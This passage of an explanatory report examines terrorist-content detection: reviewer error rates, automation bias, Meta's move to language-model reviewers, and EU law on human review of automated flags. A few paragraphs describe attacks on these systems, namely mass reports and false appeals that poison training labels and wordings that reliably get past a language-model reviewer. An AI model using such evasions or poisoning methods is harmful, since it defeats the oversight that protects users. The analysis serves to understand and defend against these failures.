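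A detector with many false positives may have the opposite effect. When eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, reviewers may get used to dismissing them and dismiss the correct one too. Measurements of either tendency among people who review terrorist content are hard to find, but an operator can test for both by hiding the detector's score and highlights in a random share of cases. If reviewers confirm 13% of flags without these cues and 20% with them, the cues are influencing their verdicts.

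### Praise, reporting and satire

Careful reviewers may still disagree, often about the purpose of a post. Suppose someone posts a dead fighter's photograph with the words "may God have mercy on him". One reviewer sees praise for a member of a banned group, and another sees condolences from a cousin. A news channel that quotes a group's statement in full informs its viewers but also gives the group an audience. A satirist has to use the group's slogans to mock them, and a reviewer who doesn't know the satirist's work may not recognize the satire.

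Overall agreement between reviewers is as misleading as a detector's overall accuracy. For example, two reviewers might label the same 1,090 items and agree that 80 are terrorist and 950 are innocent, but disagree about the other 60. They would agree on 94% of all items, but on only 57% of the 140 that at least one of them called terrorist.

How to resolve a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If they lack context, the operator can show them the account's other posts. If the policy doesn't cover a type of post, such as condolences, someone has to decide what it should say. A majority vote is a poor substitute for either, because two reviewers who don't know a dialect can outvote the one who does.

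### Arabic posts at Meta

BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, published an assessment in 2022, commissioned by Meta, of how the company handled content during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and was more likely to leave up Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also found that Arabic posts may not have gone to reviewers who understood the dialect.

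The assessment also explains the blocked #AlAqsa hashtag. A contractor's employee was working from a US Treasury list that named the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and wrongly added the name of the Al-Aqsa mosque to Meta's list. The software then applied this error to everyone who used the hashtag. BSR concluded that the bias it found was unintentional. The findings covered many kinds of content besides terrorism.

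The problem with the Arabic word "shaheed" was Meta's policy. People often translate the word as "martyr", but it also refers to victims of crimes and accidents, and it is a common name. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. Meta told the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its content decisions, that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase.

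In March 2024 the Board called for an end to this blanket ban. It recommended removing such posts only if they also contained signals of violence, such as an image of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta largely accepted the recommendation later that year.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong if they all apply the same bad rule. Reviewers who followed the old rule exactly would have agreed nearly every time, but the Board would still have considered many of their verdicts wrong.

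### How small errors spoil the labels

A reviewer who gets 95% of innocent posts right sounds reliable, but most posts are innocent. Let e be the share of innocent items that reviewers wrongly label as terrorist, and b the share of terrorist items in the pile they are reading. If they recognise every terrorist item, the share of their "terrorist" labels that are wrong is

e(1 − b) / [e(1 − b) + b]

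The table uses an error rate of 5% and numbers from the invented platform.

| Pile | Terrorist items | Innocent items | Innocent items labelled terrorist | "Terrorist" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day's review queue | 90 | 1,000 | 50 | 36% |
| Scores just below the threshold | 8 | 19,992 | about 1,000 | 99% |
| Random audit after a new disguise | 1 | 24,999 | about 1,250 | 99.9% |

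The piles most likely to contain examples of a new disguise therefore produce the worst labels.

If two reviewers make mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would cut the 50 wrong labels in the queue to two or three. But if 25 of the 50 are posts in a dialect that neither reviewer reads well, both would get those wrong, and about 26 wrong labels would remain.

Consistent reviewer mistakes do more damage in training than scattered ones, which a classifier can average out if it has enough examples. If reviewers make the same mistake every time they see the name of a certain town, the next version of the classifier will learn it and flag other people who live there.

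Changes in how reviewers label content can change a measurement, as Meta found with nudity rather than terrorism. Between two quarters, the estimated share of Instagram views that were of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes to the review process, which affected how people labelled the samples, so users hadn't necessarily posted more of it.

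### False reports and false appeals

Opponents can use these error rates to corrupt labels without deceiving anyone. Suppose a group's supporters report all 200 posts by a journalist who criticises the group. The detector had flagged none of the posts, so nobody would otherwise have reviewed them. With a 5% error rate, reviewers will wrongly remove about ten. If those ten go into the training data, the next version of the detector becomes slightly more likely to flag journalists who write about the group.

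Repeated reports of one post make it more likely to be removed. If ten reviewers each look at it without knowing that others have cleared it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will remove it.

Appeals can corrupt labels too. If supporters appeal against all 90 correct removals a day and reviewers wrongly grant 5%, the platform restores about 135 terrorist items a month. Each one enters the training data labelled as innocent, although it looks just like what the detector is supposed to catch. False appeals also lengthen the queue for people with a real complaint, like the shopkeeper.

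The operator can treat a burst of reports about one post as a single report, and give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. The number of reports should affect only how soon someone reviews a post, not its label. A second reviewer can check any verdict from a suspected campaign before it enters the training data. These defences also discount some honest reports, because many people report the same post after an attack, and a newcomer with no record may be the first to notice a new disguise.

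### Meta's machine reviewers

A machine reviewer is a language model that does the checking a person used to do. In March, Meta (2026) announced it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Those contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still handle the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

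Meta lists terrorism among the severe violations that its automated enforcement concentrates on, but its announcement contains no test results for terrorism. Meta reports that the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and that they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta thinks the systems suit areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", and gives scams and illicit drug sales as examples.

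By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It also reported that Meta planned to have the models handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the planned share for those types at more than 90% and says that Meta had already replaced the first half of the requests in 2025.

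These percentages refer to review work. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) mentions staff in its headline, but the article describes tasks. Staff numbers need not fall by the same percentage as the work, since the cases left for people may be the slowest ones. Jobs are also being cut, at first mostly among contractors. The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and that cost was the main motive, which Meta denies.

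### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. Neither figure is specific to terrorism, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that both are internal and have not been independently verified. It adds that the published accounts don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered.

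If the claim did hold for terrorism on the invented platform, a 5% error rate on innocent items would fall to 4.35%, and the number of innocent posts wrongly labelled as terrorist each day would fall from 50 to about 43. About a third of the "terrorist" labels would still be wrong, compared with 36% before.

In November 2026, Meta employees gave The Guardian a much less favourable account, saying the systems often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who called it "really a mess" and who tried to contact other teams, only to find that whole teams had disappeared. Some remaining teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff. Employees also said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could reverse a mistake.

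These were anonymous accounts from a few people who gave no error rates and may have had their own reasons to oppose the cuts. But they could be right even if Meta's figures are correct. Suppose 90% of reviews are in languages the model handles well, and the error rate for those falls from 5% to 3.9%. For the other 10%, in less common languages, it rises from 5% to 8.4%. The overall error rate would fall to 4.35%, which is 13% fewer mistakes, but speakers of the less common languages would face about two-thirds more.

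User complaints don't settle the question either. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple whose English-teaching business lost its accounts in March over alleged fraud and whose appeal was rejected. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for human review of such appeals. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times asked about, so those cases can't show how well the new tools work.

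Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The group can count only the cases it learns about, and it can't show that each one was an error or that AI caused it.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the closest thing to a public error rate. It puts enforcement precision, the share of enforcement decisions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures combine all of Meta's policies and don't separate human decisions from machine ones. They imply a far lower error rate than the leaked estimate that 77% of Arabic removals for promoting terrorism were wrong, but a global average could hide a similar failure in one language and one policy.

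A proper test of people against the machine on terrorism would require each to judge about 16,500 innocent posts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from 4.35%. The number would be somewhat lower if both judged the same posts. Meta could easily run such a test for English posts across all its policies, but it might have trouble finding enough qualified people to establish the correct answers for Kurdish posts about armed groups.

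### What machines add, and what they remove

The strongest argument for machine reviewers is that many languages have had hardly any review. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. If that is true, even a mediocre model could help with the Bengali and Kurdish propaganda that researchers keep finding. But a model that can process a language may still judge content in it poorly. Meta compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers, which it can't do in a language where it never had any.

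Machines can also adopt a new policy sooner. When Meta changed its rule on "shaheed", reviewers in many countries had to unlearn a habit, while a language model would need only new instructions. Reviewers can also get tired, or start to require more evidence after seeing a thousand harmless posts. A machine doesn't change in these ways as it works, but it may have learned to require more evidence from the start, because the training data for Meta's models included reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

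The same consistency makes a machine's mistakes easier to exploit. If supporters find a wording that gets past a language model, it will probably keep working in every country until somebody changes the model or its instructions, whereas the next human reviewer may catch a wording that a tired one let through.

A machine reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the detector. If both learned from the same past decisions, both may treat the town's name as a sign of terrorism, and the reviewer will then confirm the detector's mistake. The problem gets worse if similar models also handle the appeals and measure the results.

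In March, Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure how common violating content is. In the following report, Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. If Meta switched as planned, the two figures were measured differently, which may explain part of the fall.

The loss of fresh human labels would take longer to notice. Reviewers on the invented platform now label 90 flagged terrorist items a day. If a new disguise accounts for 5% of them, reviewers see about 30 examples a week. If machines take over nine-tenths of the work and reviewers get a random tenth, they see about three. The machine's own verdicts can fill the gap only as pseudo-labels, which risk self-poisoning. If reviewers get only the cases in which the machine has low confidence, they may never see the disguise.

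An operator can limit this loss by having people label a random 5% of the machine's cases without seeing its verdict. On the invented platform, that is about 55 posts a day, or less than half an hour's work at 30 seconds each. The sample should be larger in languages where the model has been tested little, so the operator has to keep people who can read Kurdish even after the machine handles nearly all Kurdish posts.

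## What does the law require of human review?

In the European Union, an official must check every automated match on an air passenger before the police can receive it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) relied heavily on this check when it upheld the EU's passenger data system in *Ligue des droits humains* in June 2022. EU law requires less human review of online content, where a platform may remove a post first and have a person look at it only after a complaint.

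The case is named after a Belgian human rights group that asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. A passenger name record is an airline's file on a booking, including the itinerary, contact details, baggage and means of payment.

### Two automated checks and a human one

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) describes the system. Airlines send their records to a passenger information unit in each member state 24 to 48 hours before departure, and again once boarding has closed. The unit's software can compare the records with databases of people and objects the authorities are looking for, much as Secure Flight uses watch lists. It can also test them against "pre-determined criteria", which work like the hand-written rules described earlier. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and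 profiling in the PNR system* (2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of a rule that selects passengers who bought last-minute tickets in cash for a route that drug traffickers often use.

If either comparison produces a hit, an official reviews it individually and decides whether to pass the passenger's data to the police or another authority. In 2018 and 2019, officials found on review that at least five out of six people the software identified were false matches, so its precision was about 17% at best.

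This figure combines both kinds of comparison and covers serious crimes such as drug trafficking as well as terrorism, so precision for terrorism alone could be quite different. A match also counts as correct if the unit's own reviewer upheld it, even if the passenger had done nothing wrong, so a unit whose reviewers trusted the software too readily would report fewer false matches. The CJEU accepted that the system may also miss people, but gave no figure for this.

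### Why the Court relied on the reviewers

A law that interferes with fundamental rights must be appropriate, meaning capable of achieving its aim, and go no further than strictly necessary. The CJEU held that the false matches limited the system's appropriateness but didn't make it inappropriate, because the software had already helped to find passengers who posed a risk. It added that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check.

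That check can greatly affect how many innocent passengers are reported to the police. In an invented example, the software produces 600 hits, of which 100 are correct, and reviewers recognise all 100. If they also clear 95% of the 500 innocent passengers, the police receive 125 names, 20% of them innocent. If they clear only half, the police receive 350 names, 71% of them innocent.

The Court therefore ruled that the unit may pass on a hit only if human review leaves a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria, and the unit must document the reviewers' work. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

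The Court also required units to review the criteria regularly, update them as terrorism and crime change, and use their experience to reduce false positives as far as possible. The criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. A unit that kept the same criteria for years while reviewers cleared the same kinds of passengers would probably break these rules.

Critics doubt that the reviewers can do all this. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula point out in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the Court set no limit on false positives and gave member states little guidance on how to review thousands of them. They worry about automation bias and about selective adherence, in which reviewers accept the software's result mainly when it matches their own stereotypes. Gerards adds that human profiling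 may be no more accurate or transparent than an algorithm's. None of them tested passenger information units, so it is unclear how often these problems occur there.

### Does paragraph 194 ban machine learning?

The Directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined". In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the CJEU held that this rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. The Court was concerned that such systems could make individual review redundant. It was also concerned that they might be too opaque for anyone to explain why a passenger had been flagged, which would leave the passenger with no effective way to challenge the result in court.

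Some readers think this bans machine learning in practice. The digital rights group Access Now said in a statement, which Scoop reprinted as *In A Bittersweet Ruling, EU Court Of Justice Allows EU-wide Border Surveillance*, that the Court had prohibited self-learning systems "in steps that lead to automated profiling of passengers". Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, took a slightly narrower view in *Court ruling on passenger data*, writing that authorities may not use "black box" machine learning to score passengers. That might leave room for a model that people can understand.

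Others think the Court permits machine learning under strict conditions. Thönnes (2022) argues in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that the judgment doesn't strictly ban self-learning algorithms, because some methods combine learning with human intervention. He accepts that the restriction may cover most of the AI software available at the time. Gerards finds the paragraph ambiguous but also thinks it allows machine learning under very strict conditions.

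Thönnes had worked for an organisation that was challenging the Directive in a similar case, and he wanted the Court to strike it down. He sees the narrower scope as a loophole that security agencies could use, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate it.

The permissive reading fits the Court's wording better. If the Court had meant to exclude all machine learning, it would not have needed to mention human intervention or review. But its concern about opacity also applies to a complicated model that never changes after release.

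### Three designs

The Court didn't discuss particular ways of retraining a detector, so applying its wording to them takes some interpretation.

In the first design, the detector updates itself continuously. If reviewers clear 40 passengers who paid in cash, the software might give less weight to cash payments overnight and flag different people the next morning, although nobody decided on the change. This design almost certainly fails on either reading. The reviewers made decisions about 40 passengers but never reviewed the change in weighting, which undermines any argument that they intervened by supplying the labels. Having an official check each new hit doesn't help, because paragraph 194 concerns how the assessment itself changes.

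The second design is periodic retraining with human approval. The detector stays fixed for three months while the unit trains a new version on reviewed cases. Officials test the new version, see what has changed, and decide whether to release it. This would be unlawful if the judgment is read as a general ban, but it could be lawful on the permissive reading.

How well officials can review the criteria depends on what they can see. If the model adds up points for ten features of a booking, they can read the old and new weights side by side and ask why one has doubled. If it is a neural network with millions of weights, they can approve only its test results, which arguably isn't a review of the criteria. The reviewer who later handles a hit from the network would also struggle to explain it.

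Officials would also have to check for discrimination. The Directive forbids criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, and the CJEU held that this ban also covers indirect discrimination. For example, a model that isn't given a passenger's religion may still learn to use their address as a proxy for it.

The third design uses a model only to suggest patterns. An analyst studies the suggestions and writes a rule, such as one that flags a certain combination of route, late booking and cash payment unless the passenger has made the same trip many times. The software that screens passengers contains only the rule. This design is the safest of the three because the Directive expressly allows units to analyse passenger data to update or create criteria. But Access Now's wording could still cover the model, because the model's suggestions are a step that leads to profiling.

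Human authorship isn't enough if the analyst simply copies what the model suggests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that the facts and evidence behind the choice of whom to target must already be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion. An officer's purely subjective expectation doesn't establish the necessary connection between passenger data and crime, and an unexplained correlation may not either.

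The third design also has a security drawback, because a group can work out and avoid a short fixed rule more easily than a complicated model. The Court allowed some secrecy for this reason. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, but the authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. A court that reviews the decision must be able to examine them. The passenger must also be able to examine them at that stage, unless state security is at risk.

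Evelien Brouwer argues in *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, 2023) that even with these safeguards, individuals and courts will still find it difficult to prove that such a decision was discriminatory.

### Review of online content

The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, Regulation 2021/784, has applied since June 2022. Its best-known rule requires a platform to remove an item, or block access to it across the EU, within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority. The authority has already judged the item, so the hour is mainly for carrying out the order. A platform that has never had an order from that authority gets information on the procedure at least 12 hours before the first one, except in an emergency.

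The regulation has separate rules for a platform's own detector. If an authority finds that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, for instance because the platform has received two or more final removal orders in a year, the platform must take measures against that content. The platform chooses the measures, and the authority can't require automated tools. But if the platform uses technology for this purpose, Article 5 requires effective safeguards against wrong removals, "in particular through human oversight and verification". Unlike the Directive on passengers, this article doesn't clearly require a person to check every flag before the platform acts.

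The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all illegal content as well as breaches of a platform's own rules. A platform must give reasons for removing a post and disclose whether it used automation. Users have at least six months to complain. Under Article 20, the platform can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

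| | Air passengers | Terrorist content regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check before action | Every hit | Oversight and verification, but not clearly of every item | No general requirement |
| Challenge to a mistake | Courts and data protection authorities | Complaint about the platform's own measures, with an answer within two weeks | Complaint under staff supervision |
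| Duty to improve the detector | Units must review their criteria regularly | No specific duty to retrain | No specific duty to retrain |

If the platform removed the shopkeeper's innocent post about her town as terrorist content under such measures, she could use either complaint procedure. A person who reported the football video could also complain under the Digital Services Act if the platform decided to leave it up. Platforms can therefore learn about missed detections as well as false positives from complaints.

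If a platform gives more of its review work to language models, a model could recommend a decision on the shopkeeper's complaint, but under Article 20 it couldn't decide the complaint alone. How much a supervisor has to do is less clear, because the Act doesn't specify how many complaints they must read. Someone who reads every complaint plainly supervises the decisions, while someone who glances at a weekly error rate for 10,000 of them probably doesn't. The Act also exempts most small platforms from this duty, including many of the kind that Tech Against Terrorism sends alerts to.

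Neither law requires a platform to change its training data after a successful complaint, so a platform can lawfully restore the shopkeeper's post without correcting the post's label. The Digital Services Act does require platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official language of the EU's member states. Arabic, Kurdish and Bengali aren't official in any member state, so this rule doesn't guarantee separate figures for some of the languages in which detection seems weakest.

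### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list includes systems that authorities use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes, and systems that assess the security risk posed by people entering the EU. A trained model for passenger screening would probably qualify, but ordinary content moderation isn't on the list.

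Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A screening model that keeps sending officers to passengers on one route could create such a loop, much as the patrol software described earlier did with neighbourhoods.

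The Act therefore covers high-risk systems that keep learning, whereas paragraph 194 of the judgment rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment without human intervention or review. Complying with the Act doesn't exempt a developer from the judgment, because classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other EU laws. If periodic retraining substantially changes a high-risk system, the system must be assessed again for compliance with the Act. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

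The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service could run a similar model outside these rules. It also isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover the screening software in the third design, although it might cover the model that suggested the rule.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, including policing and border control, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

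### Speed against review

The one-hour rule puts the most pressure on platforms with few staff. A company with nobody working at night may connect removal orders directly to its deletion software, so nobody there will notice if an authority has sent the wrong web address. Systematic failure to meet the deadline can cost a platform up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, so it usually risks less money by deleting material before checking the order than by missing the deadline.

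The deadline applies only to the items named in an order. After the Odintsovo attack, GIFCT's members added about 210 distinct items an hour to their shared database. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer could check only 120 an hour. A platform that wanted to remove every copy within the same deadline would have to let software make many of the decisions.

Passenger information units usually have longer, because the first set of records arrives at least a day before the flight. But if a late booking appears only in the second set, the reviewer may have only the length of the flight to decide.

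### Deleting data that retraining needs

The Directive let passenger information units keep everyone's records for five years. The CJEU allowed five-year storage only where there is objective evidence of a risk, such as a hit that a reviewer has confirmed. It held that storing everyone else's records beyond six months isn't strictly necessary.

This protects many millions of innocent travellers, but it removes the corrections that a detector could learn from. In the example with 600 hits, after six months the unit may still have the 100 confirmed cases, but it should have deleted the 500 false ones and the records of everyone it never flagged. The older data would then contain only suspicious passengers, so a classifier trained on it couldn't learn what distinguishes them from innocent ones.

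The Directive lets a unit store the result of a false match to prevent a repeat, but only until the unit must delete the underlying record. Suppose a man has the same name and date of birth as someone the police want. If he flies every month, the unit can keep a recent record that he isn't the wanted man. If he flies once a year, the unit will probably have deleted that record before his next trip, and the software may flag him every time.

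The regulation on terrorist content creates a similar problem online. Article 6 requires platforms to preserve removed terrorist content for six months, or longer if a court or authority needs it for a case. They may use the preserved copies only for complaints, legal review and terrorism investigations, not for training a detector. To train on such material, a platform would probably need to keep it separately and justify doing so under data protection law.

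Hand-written rules are easier to correct within these limits than classifiers are. A unit can record that one rule produced 300 hits last year and that reviewers confirmed two, without keeping anything that identifies the passengers. An analyst can use those counts to narrow or withdraw the rule, while correcting a classifier would require the 300 individual records.
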